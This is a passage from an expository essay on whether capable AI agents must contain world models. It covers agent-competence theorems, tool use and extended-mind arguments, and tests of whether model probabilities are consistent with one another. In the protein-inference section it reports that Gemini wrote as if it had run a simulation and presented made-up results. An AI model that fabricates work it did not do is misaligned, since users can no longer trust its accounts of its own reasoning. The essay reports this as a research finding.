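The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a push to the right moves the token from square 3 to square 4. The researcher asks an agent that already plays the game to make 50 such pushes, returning to square 3 after each one. The agent's first command is its bet. "Left" wins if at most *k* of the 50 pushes move the token to square 4, and "right" wins if more than *k* do.

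The true probability is 0.9, so about 45 of the 50 pushes should succeed. A competent agent will bet on "more than *k*" when *k* is 10 and on "at most *k*" when *k* is 49. The researcher raises *k* one step at a time and notes where the bet switches. The chance of at most 44 successes is 38% and the chance of at most 45 is 57%, so a perfect agent switches at 45. Dividing 45 by 50 gives 0.9. The researcher needs only the agent's first command each time and never has to watch a push.

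A less competent agent may switch in slightly the wrong place. With δ = 0.5, it can take the worse bet if that bet is at least half as likely to win as the better one. It could then switch at 44, 45 or 46, giving estimates of 0.88, 0.90 or 0.92. More attempts make the estimate more precise. Each attempt takes two sub-goals and the first command adds one, so 50 attempts make a goal of depth 101.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of this method on an agent in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent didn't meet the theorem's standard, because at every depth they tested it failed completely at some goals. But its average failure rate was low, and the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*.

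Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, has since proved that good average performance on the bets is enough, though the guarantee is weaker. One part of the error shrinks with more attempts, but another part depends on the average failure rate and doesn't shrink. An agent can do very well on average and still do very badly on the bets about a few particular transitions.

### Agents that need only the next step

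Suppose the token is on square 3 and the goal is to have it on square 4 after one command. The best command is "right" whether a push works 90% of the time or 10% of the time, so we can't tell from the agent's choice how often a push works. Richens and colleagues prove more generally that even if an agent always makes the best choice for the next step, nobody can recover the transition probabilities from its choices to any useful accuracy, and the agent need not have learned them.

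This agrees with the Connect 4 example of Vafa and colleagues, in which a program with no information about the board almost always made legal moves. Language models may still need a world model, even though they produce one token at a time. They have to give a probability for each possible token, which takes more information than picking the best action. A model working as an agent may also pursue a goal that takes thousands of tokens to reach.

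### Random choices and hidden states

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation and can see everything in its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) removes both assumptions.

If an agent chooses at random, the guarantee applies only when its failure rate is below one half. Otherwise, an agent that had learned nothing could qualify by tossing a coin between "at most *k*" and "more than *k*". Exactly one of these always comes true, so the agent would succeed half the time, which is at least half as often as the best agent. The guarantee is also looser for random agents. For a probability of 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 50 attempts, the largest possible error is about 0.12, compared with 0.07 for agents that don't choose at random.

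The result for hidden states is stranger, because the theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. In the five-square game, this would be like playing with the token inside a closed box. The agent could issue commands at random until it had unknowingly made 50 pushes from square 3. Since the goals set no time limit, this works as well as any other method. The agent needs knowledge only for its first choice, when it bets on how many pushes will succeed.

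Cifuentes points out that such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has, because the goals are defined by the true state rather than by what the agent observes. If they were defined only by observations, the result might not hold, since an agent that always saw the same thing would not need to learn where the token goes. The result might also fail under a time limit, because random wandering would no longer be the best method.

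Nayebi instead asks what an agent must be able to predict about its own future observations. A simple bet on whether something will happen shows only which outcome the agent should consider more likely, so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 can lead to the same choice. To recover the probability, a researcher must offer the same bet against lotteries with many different odds. The traveller needed to remember the chance of rain for the same reason.

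Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The original goals combine every order in which a given number of pushes could succeed, while the new ones compare a run of successes with a run of failures. Suppose a perfect agent would rather bet on 21 successes in a row than on one failure, but would rather bet on one failure than on 22 successes. The probability of success must then be between 0.897 and 0.901.

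### How far the premises reach

The proof assumes a fixed environment with a finite number of states, and it needs the agent to return to the same state many times. The real world doesn't meet these conditions, since nobody can return to the time before a financial crisis or a patient's death. The theorem might still apply approximately to parts of the world that do repeat, such as chemical reactions or the behaviour of a computer program.

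The 2025 theorem assumes that the world doesn't change, so it covers new trips through the same streets but not the tests that reveal a missing map by closing a street, which changes the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues note that adapting to a changed world requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one. Nayebi proves that even exact transition probabilities don't in general determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, as with the five-square machines that had one motor or two.

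The theorem's most demanding premise is competence. The agent must succeed at long sequences of actions, whereas superhuman knowledge requires only right answers. The theorem also compares the agent with the best possible agent, so a system could outperform every human expert and still fall far short. The language models predicted the effects of changes in Freeciv poorly, which suggests that current models may not meet this standard even in small worlds.

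*World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that when the world is too big for an agent to learn in full, competence at every goal is "generically unattainable". Its narrower result is that if an agent is competent at some goals, its behaviour must contain accurate estimates of the transitions those goals test. An AI that was very good at chemistry but poor at planning weddings would have to contain a lot of information about chemistry, but perhaps little about weddings.

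A competent agent can still fail to learn about rare events. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the error can be up to 0.015 for an agent with δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 101. This is larger than the probability, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard. That gap is serious if the event is a reactor failure or a drug's fatal side effect. Guaranteeing an error below 0.001 would take goals of depth 22,000.

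Even with these limits, the theorem is useful for choosing tests. It implies that an agent with badly wrong information about a common transition must do much worse than it could at some long goal. Long tasks whose steps depend on one another are therefore more likely than single questions, even hard ones, to reveal that a system is a patchwork.

### Recoverable information and a single model

Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent can't become general without learning a world model, even if nobody builds one into it. But they say their theorem proves only that the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

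A lookup table shows how large this gap is. The five-square game has 5 × 2 × 5 = 50 transition probabilities, one for each combination of square, command and next square. With 50 attempts per bet, *k* can take 51 values, so a table of 2,550 bets would cover every case. An agent with this table and a few rules for returning the token to the right square would do as well as possible on every goal in the proof. A researcher could recover the figure of 0.9 from the agent's bets, although it appears nowhere in the table, so the table contains a world model in the theorem's sense.

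The stored bets don't have to agree with one another. The researcher uses separate bets to estimate how often a push to the right from square 3 works (the true rate is 0.9) and how often it fails (0.1). An agent with δ = 0.5 could give estimates of 0.92 and 0.12, which add up to 1.04. The theorem limits the error in each estimate but doesn't require the estimates to be coherent. As the goals get deeper, both estimates get closer to the truth and the contradiction shrinks. At any depth, though, a competent agent may have slightly inconsistent information spread over thousands of separate rules.

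A better argument against a plain table, separate from the theorem, is that it would need too much storage. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth. An agent competent at all of them couldn't store an answer for each, just as nobody could build Block's conversation machine. But a patchwork of rules would also need less storage than a table, and none of these proofs excludes one.

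The theorems also give no reason to expect one shared store of information. Nayebi considers tasks that fall into separate groups and shows that the agent's memory must preserve the distinctions that matter within each group. He takes this to favour storing information in modules. If no task combines chemistry with geography, an agent can keep the two apart without performing worse. Integration helps when a task needs both, or when a correction in one place should change answers elsewhere. The theorems would have to include such tasks to have any bearing on integration.

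### Whether tools belong to the agent

None of these proofs covers an agent that consults tools, so the argument here extends the 2025 theorem and is not a published result. In the example of the caller with the earpiece, the caller could be a language model and the route service a tool.

If the language model and the route service together count as the agent, and they are competent enough, the theorem applies to the pair, and someone could recover the street plan from their choices. But all the information might be in the route service's database, and the language model might only pass on questions and answers.

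If the service counts as part of the environment, phoning it is an action and its reply is part of what happens next. What the language model needs to know then depends on whether it can call before it bets. In the proof, the agent's first action is its bet, so it can't call first. A language model that knew nothing about the city could only guess, and one that reliably bet well would need to have learned the probabilities already. If the rules allowed one call before the bet, the language model could bet perfectly by following the service's advice. Someone studying how it responded to each reply would learn that it follows that advice, but would learn nothing about the streets.

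The service's database is also hidden from a caller that receives only short replies, so the 2025 theorem no longer applies, and Cifuentes's extension still requires the agent to bet first. An AI with good tools could therefore succeed at nearly everything people ask of it without a world model of its own, as long as it always had time to consult them. To find out whether it has a world model, a tester would have to make it commit to a plan before it could consult anything.

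## Knowledge that depends on external tools

Some researchers think that much of what looks like knowledge inside a person, a robot or a language model depends on a constant exchange with things outside it. In AI, this idea goes back to robots that collected rubbish. These researchers see nothing odd in an AI that succeeds by consulting tools.

### Robots that look instead of remembering

Traditional robots described their surroundings in symbols, reasoned about the description and then acted. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) argued that the description was unnecessary. He wrote that the world is its own best model, meaning that it is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot that senses the right things often enough doesn't need a copy.

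His laboratory's robot Herbert wandered around offices and took empty drink cans from people's desks. Separate modules found the cans, moved the arm and closed the hand, without sending each other messages. The can-finder steered the robot until a can was in front of the arm. The arm's program monitored the wheels and made the arm search when they stopped turning. When something broke an infrared beam between the fingers, the hand closed and the arm pulled back. Herbert would take a can from a person in the same way, because none of its programs required the can to be on a desk.

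An onlooker might well have thought that Herbert remembered where the can was. In fact the stationary wheels did the work of that memory.

This works only for things that the robot can sense here and now. Craik's engineer wants to know whether a bridge will bear a train before any train crosses it, and he can't find out just by looking at the bridge. Brooks's laboratory also built a robot called Toto, which made a map so that it could travel to places it couldn't see. Each time Toto recognised a new landmark, one of its small programs became the program for that place and formed links with those for neighbouring places. To plan a trip, Toto spread a signal from the goal along these links. It had no central store, but its links held information about which places lead to which.

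*Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, proposed operating systems and databases as environments for AI research in place of the physical world. Today's AI agents work in environments like these. An agent can reopen a file instead of remembering it, and the file will include any changes other people have made in the meantime.

### A notebook as part of the mind

*The Extended Mind*, a 1998 paper by the philosophers Clark and Chalmers, argues that an object outside the head can hold part of what someone believes. In the paper's example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and walks to 53rd Street too. Clark and Chalmers say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street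 before she searched her memory. They conclude that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook plays the same role for him that memory plays for her.

"The Extended Mind" lists four features that make Otto's notebook a clear case of beliefs held outside the head. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook, he can easily get the information in it, he automatically accepts what he finds, and he consciously accepted it when he wrote it down. The paper leaves open whether the fourth feature is necessary. In 1998, it said the internet would probably fail the test for most people.

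A language model that always reads a file of its own notes is quite like Otto. A model with a search engine is less like him, because it shouldn't automatically accept what it finds. If it did, it would fit Clark and Chalmers's description better but give worse answers. The features that make a tool part of a mind therefore differ from those that make a system reliable.

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa ridicule the argument with a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is "coupled to the mathematician". They object that connecting something to a thinker doesn't make it part of the thinking, whatever goes on inside it. Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*. One possible answer is that no single neuron thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 either, so the claim has to be about the whole system, not each part.

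That answer seems right but incomplete, because it doesn't show how much each part contributes. Otto's notebook only stores an address, and Otto does everything else. The route service does nearly everything for the taxi's caller. Both pairs might count as extended minds, but if the street ahead were closed and neither Otto nor the caller could consult anything, Otto would cope much better.

A notebook can also integrate information. If Otto corrects the museum's address once, every later plan will use the new one, just as a correction to the hospital's shared allergy list reaches both the ward and the pharmacy.

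### The claim that there is no inner picture

The computational psychologist Elan Barenholtz goes further than Clark and Chalmers. In *LLMs show that perception doesn't reveal reality* (December 2026), he claimed that a language model stores no facts and no model of the world. It writes one word at a time and feeds each word back in to produce the next. He thinks the brain works similarly, feeding each experience and action back in to build the next one. On his view, how far away a door looks is a cue for how to move through it, not part of a picture of the room.

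He argues that the brain exists to produce useful behaviour. If the senses supply enough information to reconstruct the world, the brain could use that information to guide behaviour directly, which would make the reconstruction unnecessary.

That may be true for a robot with one job, but a system with many jobs can save a lot of storage by working out the state once and using it for all of them. Information also often arrives before anyone knows what it will be needed for, like the traveller's view of the sky at breakfast. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent which succeeds at enough goals that take many steps must contain, in some form, information about how its world changes.

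The experiments that look inside networks are even harder for Barenholtz to explain. Othello-GPT could have chosen legal moves using only the list of moves it was given, but it worked out the state of the board anyway and used it. If a language model can name the capital of Texas without a tool, the fact must be stored in its weights somehow, even if not as a sentence.

Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, agrees with Barenholtz about language models but not about people. Perc describes the models as "walks on high-dimensional graphs of linguistic transitions" and contrasts them with human judgement, which draws on experience and causal reasoning. However, the transition model for the token on five squares is also a graph, with squares for points and pushes for links. Describing something as a walk on a graph therefore doesn't rule out a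 world model unless the points stand only for words, not for states of the world.

### Traces that save memory

Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, prove that traces in the environment can reduce what an agent has to remember. They call an observation *o* an *artifact* if it guarantees that the agent made some other observation *o*′ earlier:

P(*o*′ earlier | *o* now) = 1.

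In their example, a reader called Alice marks her place by folding the corner of a page. Whenever she sees the folded page, she knows she must have seen it unfolded before.

The theorem concerns an agent's history, the sequence of everything it has observed and done. If a history *H* has more than one observation and includes an artifact, there is a history *H*′ with one observation fewer that is just as useful for predicting what comes next:

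I(next observation; *H*) = I(next observation; *H*′).

Here I is *mutual information*, which measures how much you can learn about one thing from another. Alice can drop the unfolded page from her history because the fold already implies it.

This result guarantees saving only one observation, and it applies only to traces that are completely certain. Footprints in the snow would not qualify if they might be someone else's.

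The experiments show larger reductions in memory. Simulated agents learned by trial and error to find a goal on a 13 × 13 grid. The researchers measured an agent's memory by the number of adjustable weights it had for each possible move, and varied that number. When the shortest path was visible on the floor, an agent with 16 weights per move collected more reward than one with 64 weights and no path. Without a path, agents of this type needed at least 256 weights to reach the goal.

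A path that researchers draw to the goal is more like a set of directions than a memory. The better test used a slowly fading trail that the agent left as it moved. An agent with 256 weights per move and a trail did at least as well as a larger agent without a trail, although it received no reward for leaving or following the trail. The evidence for agents of other sizes was weaker.

Martin and colleagues studied only small agents, but a language model working as an agent leaves similar traces. Its earlier text stays in the conversation, and it may also keep notes or a half-finished program. If it reads "tests 1 to 40 pass" in its notes, it doesn't need to remember running them. The note can replace that memory only if it was true and nobody has changed the program since.

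### Tight and loose coupling

Two parts of a system are *tightly coupled* if they exchange information continuously or share internal state, so that a change in one immediately affects the other. The layers of a neural network are tightly coupled, since each passes thousands of numbers to the next. Parts are *loosely coupled* if they exchange only short messages and neither holds the other's internal state. Herbert's 24 processors were loosely coupled, because each could send at most ten 24-bit packets per second. A language model and a search engine are also loosely coupled, because the model sends a few words and gets some text back.

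Even a fairly slow link to an external tool can be worth using. Clark and Chalmers cite a study of the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes together. Turning a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Players therefore often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it fits.

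Clark and Chalmers argue that a slow link doesn't stop information from counting as a belief, since someone whose memory was poorly connected to the rest of her brain would still believe what she could recall. But a limited connection does affect reliability, because a short message leaves out the assumptions behind it. For example, a route service may reply "turn left" without indicating whether it assumed a bridge was open. If a language model consults two tools with incompatible assumptions, it may receive two reasonable-looking answers with no sign of the conflict, and then has to find the contradiction itself.

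### What a tool supplies and what it leaves to the model

A language model can use a notes file as memory, a search engine to find news from after its training, and a proof checker to reject bad proofs. It can also use a programming environment for calculations, such as running the simulator that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote of the strategy game Freeciv.

The up-to-date facts a chatbot looks up can be less dependable than they seem. Developers often connect a chatbot to a collection of documents, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*. The software turns the question and the documents into lists of numbers, then fetches the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* points out that this may fetch the wrong material when several documents have similar numbers. For example, a question about the side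 effects of a drug's tablet form might bring up a page about its injection.

The model still has to choose what to check. Suppose a shop sold 240 umbrellas in a wet April and 160 in a dry one. A calculator can confirm that it sold 50% more in the wet month, but it can't show whether rain was the reason. The model has to identify other possible reasons to check, such as a price cut.

The model must also detect implausible results. Suppose a nurse asks an AI agent for a patient's dose of a drug given at 15 milligrams per kilogram. The patient weighs 70 kilograms, but someone has typed 700 into the hospital's database. The agent's calculator multiplies 15 by 700 and returns 10,500 milligrams, ten times the right dose. The database and the calculator both worked properly, so only the model can catch the error.

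A rule of thumb such as "query any weight above 300 kilograms" would be enough here. It wouldn't catch the error if a four-year-old's weight appeared as 170 kilograms instead of 17. The system would have to consider weight and age together to notice that. More rules could cover this case, but a system with an integrated model of patients would need fewer of them.

### A model that proposes and verifiers that check

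Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argues that language models can't guarantee correct answers, even when they reason step by step, according to Communications of the ACM. In his design, *LLM-Modulo*, a language model proposes solutions and separate symbolic tools check them. Google's AlphaProof works this way on problems from the Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It keeps writing proofs in Lean until Lean's checker accepts one.

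A verifier can make an unreliable proposer very reliable. If each attempt has a probability *p* of being right, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A model that is right only 1% of the time has a 95% chance of finding a correct answer within 300 attempts. When an external verifier rejects the failures, the user sees only the success and may think the model is an expert.

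But if the model is right once in a billion attempts, 300 attempts will almost certainly fail, and a 95% chance of at least one correct answer would take about three billion. A verifier can pick out a good proposal only after someone or something has produced it. A verifier that identifies the faulty step in a proposal is more useful than one that only rejects it, because it can help the model make a better next attempt.

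The design also needs requirements that a program can check. Software can check whether a wedding plan gets the guests to the ceremony on time, but not whether they will enjoy it. Communications of the ACM notes that developers have to adapt the tools to each application and that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, which receive questions on any subject.

### Probabilities that guarantee a loss

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested how written context, reasoning and tools each affect a model's beliefs. They first checked whether the probabilities a model gives are consistent with one another.

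A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that each look fair by someone's stated probabilities but together guarantee that person a loss. Suppose exactly one of two outcomes, A and B, must occur, and an AI gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.5. It should be willing to pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if A occurs, and 0.50 for a ticket that pays 1 if B occurs. If it buys both, it spends 1.10 and gets back exactly 1, so it loses 0.10 whichever outcome occurs. A Dutch book is possible exactly when the probabilities break the basic laws of probability, so looking for one can show whether an AI's probabilities are consistent before anyone knows which outcome will occur.

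Filbry and colleagues asked three models about future events, using ten sets of related questions for each of three laws. The table shows answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, gave in separate chats.

| First question | Second question | Answers | What consistency requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a Democrat win the 2028 US presidential election? | Will a candidate who is not a Democrat win? | 50%, 55% | A total of 100% |
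| Will Russia control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026? | Will it control at least 75%? | 60%, 80% | A second answer no higher than the first |
| Will direct conflict between India and Pakistan cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027? | Will the death toll reach four figures? | 3%, 10% | The same answer twice |

When each question had its own chat, the models' answers broke the law in more than half the sets for almost every combination of model and law. When the related questions followed one another in one chat, Gemini's rate fell to 10%, and Gemma 4, a smaller Google model, broke a law in one of the 30 sets.

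The test counts any violation, however small, and the models chose their words with some randomness, so a few contradictions may be noise. One pair also treats courts "blocking" a rule and "striking it down" as the same event, although a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. But noise is unlikely to explain the answers about Taiwan, where Gemini gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine the island before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not.

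Filbry and colleagues suggest that the models can apply the laws of probability but have no lasting representation shared across chats. The better results within one chat don't show that those answers come from a shared belief, because a model that can see its earlier answer of 50% only has to subtract it from 100%. It could do the same with almost any first answer, since the conversation works as external memory, like Alice's folded page.

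They recommend that AI systems for science keep an explicit record of their beliefs that carries over from chat to chat and that people can inspect. This record would be the AI's version of Otto's notebook. It could make the whole system more coherent without changing the language model.

### Updating beliefs with reasoning and code

Filbry and colleagues then tested how models change their probabilities when new evidence arrives. The correct method is *Bayes' rule*:

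P(hypothesis | result) ∝ P(result | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis).

One test was a game of Twenty Questions about animals. The other, ProteinWorld, used invented proteins so the models couldn't rely on what they had learned in training. The prompt described how each protein's properties varied and what each experiment would measure. The model then had to identify the protein.

In one example, four proteins were equally likely at first, and an experiment returned the value −1.4657. Based on the figures in the prompt, that value has a probability density of 0.354 for a protein called Xylocorein, 0.012 for Nebulase and practically zero for the other two. The probability that the protein is Xylocorein should therefore be 0.354/(0.354 + 0.012), or 0.967. Gemma gave 0.643 when it had to answer at once and 0.967 when it could reason first.

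Without reasoning, every model's final probability for the true answer was more than 30 percentage points below that of a program that applied Bayes' rule perfectly and chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the largest Gemma model matched that program in the simple protein worlds. In Twenty Questions, the model's updates stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

Harder worlds had no exact formula. The standard approach is *Monte Carlo* simulation, which averages over many randomly generated examples. The next table compares the probabilities Gemini gave in one such world with reference values calculated by simulation.

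| Protein | Reasoning only | Reasoning and code | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.102 | 0.372 | 0.360 |
| Glycorectin | 0.008 | 0.214 | 0.216 |
| Luminase | 0.043 | 0.148 | 0.162 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.847 | 0.266 | 0.261 |

Gemini understood the problem without code. It set out the right equations, recognised that they had no exact solution and named Monte Carlo simulation as the method to use. Then it wrote as if it had run the simulation and reported made-up results. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it used rough averages and gave Luminase and Somatoplexin a probability of zero. This is a particularly bad mistake because Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior probability, so no later evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. When Gemini could run Python, it wrote a correct simulation with a million random examples for each protein. Gemma recognised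 that it had no code tool and didn't invent a simulation.

In this experiment, the tool supplied the calculation and the language model supplied the structure of the problem. A system that only repeated the tool's answers could not have written the program. But the prompt had already described how the invented world worked. The experiment shows that a language model can turn a written description of a world into a working simulation, but not that it has a working model of real proteins.

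The best way to divide work between a language model and outside software also changes as models improve. An earlier system, BED-LLM, asked the model only small questions, such as how likely the answer "yes" would be if the animal were a penguin, and combined the replies in outside software. Filbry and colleagues rebuilt it and found that recent models with reasoning did about as well at Twenty Questions when they handled everything themselves. The models in the study were not the strongest of 2026, so newer ones may need less outside help with problems of this size.

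### The mathematics of 2026

If tools explain most of AI's success, AI should succeed most where a program can check every step. Mathematics fits this. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximations is as hard as solving problems for which nobody knows a fast method. In November the company released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. The disproof also passed Lean's checks, as Sophie Huiberts reported that month in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*.

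The Lean check shows that the results are correct, but not where the ideas came from. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. That construction couldn't have come from Lean, because a proof checker can only confirm that a construction works.

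The Jacobian conjecture is a clearer example of the same point. It concerned maps made from polynomials, such as the one that moves the point (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*). This map's *Jacobian determinant*, which measures how much it stretches the space around each point, is 1 everywhere. Another polynomial map, which moves (*x*, *y*) to (*x* − *y*², *y*), undoes it. The conjecture was that if a polynomial map's determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes it.

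By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. A counterexample can be checked by calculating the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place, which shows that the map has no inverse. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that this one is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

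A fast checker helps little on its own, because there can be too many candidates to test. In three dimensions, a map made from polynomials of degree three or less has 60 coefficients. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be 3⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10²⁸, possible maps. Testing them at a trillion a second would take more than a billion years, and allowing higher degrees would take far longer.

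The model must therefore have been much more likely to propose good candidates than random guessing would be. It could have done this with an accurate model of how polynomial maps behave, or with a large collection of known tricks that it combined in a new way. Tao's observation counts against the idea that the success came mostly from checking, but it doesn't show which of these the model used.

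### Ability where feedback exists

Verifiers can also contribute during training, by supplying the rewards in reinforcement learning. The model keeps the resulting ability after the verifier is removed, so part of the tool's contribution is then in the model itself, either as a better world model or as more rules.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that this is the main way AI systems now improve, and that they become good at what they can practise. The internet contains vast amounts of computer code, but for most other work it contains only descriptions and advice, so learning that work from text is like learning chess from commentary instead of games. Reed's example is the board game Dominion, which Claude can write about convincingly but doesn't play very well.

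The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed points out that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. An AI trained only against the graders could therefore improve its score more than its usefulness.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe the resulting pattern in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Epoch AI reported similar weaknesses the same month after testing models on its own research work.

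Reed admits that the argument is partly a guess, and its strongest version seems too strong. No counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture were known, so nobody could have practised finding them, and Fable must have applied what it learned from other mathematics. It is unclear how far such learning carries over. Reed describes engineers who spend a week building a practice environment to fix one failure, as one would expect if each fix added another rule to a patchwork. But an AI with an excellent model of polynomials and no model of wedding guests would show the same gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks.

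We therefore can't tell from the gap alone whether a system has a world model. A better test would compare a model's performance on the same problems with and without its tools, as Filbry and colleagues did, but in fields where the prompt doesn't explain how the world works.

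## Whether a model's separate answers agree with one another

Researchers can also look for an integrated world model by asking a system related questions and checking whether its answers can all be true together. This *consistency check* doesn't require anyone to know the right answers, so it works even on a chess engine that no human can beat.

A navigator who works from one map will give the same distance from the station to the hospital as from the hospital to the station. If the two answers come from separate rules, they may differ. A clear contradiction is easier to interpret than agreement, because it is good evidence that a system either didn't draw both answers from the same information or couldn't read that information reliably.

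### Agreement without a shared model

A system can make its answers agree as it goes along. The models in the Dutch book tests by Filbry and colleagues mostly did this when related questions were asked in the same chat. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes a subtler case, a game of Twenty Questions in which a language model secretly chooses an object. Suppose it chooses a horse and answers that the object is an animal and bigger than a dog. It could then switch to a cow without contradicting its earlier answers.

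A model's answers can also agree because it hedges. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) proves that a model with no reasoning ability can score perfectly on coherence, for example by giving every statement and its negation a probability of 0.5. The memoriser with 9,900 correct rules would pass any check on the routes those rules cover, because correct answers always agree with one another.

Agreement among a model's answers is most informative when they are wrong. If a navigator's routes, distances and directions all put the hospital one block too far north, they probably come from a single faulty map, because separate rules would be unlikely to share the same mistake.

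### One probability reached in two ways

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, compared models' direct answers with the answers implied by their replies to smaller questions. Suppose a newspaper reports that a factory will close. Let *X* be "the factory will close" and *z* be "the newspaper is careful". By the law of total probability,

P(*X*) = P(*z*) P(*X* | *z*) + P(not *z*) P(*X* | not *z*).

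Say a model gives the newspaper a 0.7 chance of being careful. It gives closure a probability of 0.9 if the newspaper is careful and 0.2 if it isn't. The sum is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, so a direct answer of 0.75 conflicts with the model's other answers. Potash measured the gap in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*):

ln(0.75/0.25) − ln(0.69/0.31) ≈ 1.10 − 0.80 = 0.30.

On this scale, a change from 1% to 2% is about as serious as one from 33% to 50%.

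The test covered seven frontier models. Each question went to the model in a separate call with the same records, so the model had no access to its other answers. The records included news sources' past accuracy, inspection logs for faulty pumps, and reports about invented people and companies, which no model could have memorized. Some versions stated every probability as a number, while others used words such as "usually". Potash also calculated the true probability for each item to measure accuracy separately from consistency. All columns in the table except the last are in log-odds.

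| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Rewording noise | Average error | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 6,700 |
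| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1,100 |

On average, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from their sums by 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model. All seven models were almost perfectly consistent on news and pump problems that stated every probability, since these were ordinary calculations. The gaps were largest for claims with several linked parts that were described in words, where Haiku averaged 0.80 and GPT-6.1 Sol 0.16.

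Some of this is only sensitivity to wording. Potash asked a subset of the questions in three ways, such as "What is the probability that..." and "How likely is it that...". If the gaps for one item are +0.3, 0 and −0.3, the answers are unstable but average out. If all three are +0.3, the judgments themselves conflict. Let *r̄* be an item's average gap over the three wordings and σ² the variance that rewording causes. The persistent gap is then

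√(mean of *r̄*² − σ²/3),

where subtracting σ²/3 removes the noise left in an average of three.

GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but Gemini's gaps persisted when the wording changed. GLM's mostly scattered around zero, so asking several times and averaging would remove much of the conflict. These estimates are rough because they rest on only 83 comparisons. The persistent gap was clearly above zero for Haiku, Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-6.1 Sol, though it was small for GPT-6.1 Sol. For Opus the estimate was zero, but the true value could be as high as 0.14.

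The persistent contradictions pointed in different directions on different items, so no fixed correction would remove them. DeepSeek, for example, was almost exactly consistent on most items and well off on a few. One slip came in a related test of cause and effect. A table showed whether 300 batteries from two production lines had kept their capacity after slow or fast charging. The older line had made 54% of the batteries. Among slow-charged batteries, 79.1% from the older line had kept their capacity, compared with 38.6% from the newer one. If someone charged every battery slowly, the proportion that kept their capacity should be

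0.54 × 0.791 + 0.46 × 0.386 ≈ 0.605.

In separate calls, DeepSeek correctly gave all these figures, which are enough to work out the causal answer. But when asked for that answer directly, it gave 0.6735. That figure reflects only a correlation, because it is the proportion among the batteries that technicians had actually charged slowly, most of which came from the older line.

### Gaps, errors and reasoning

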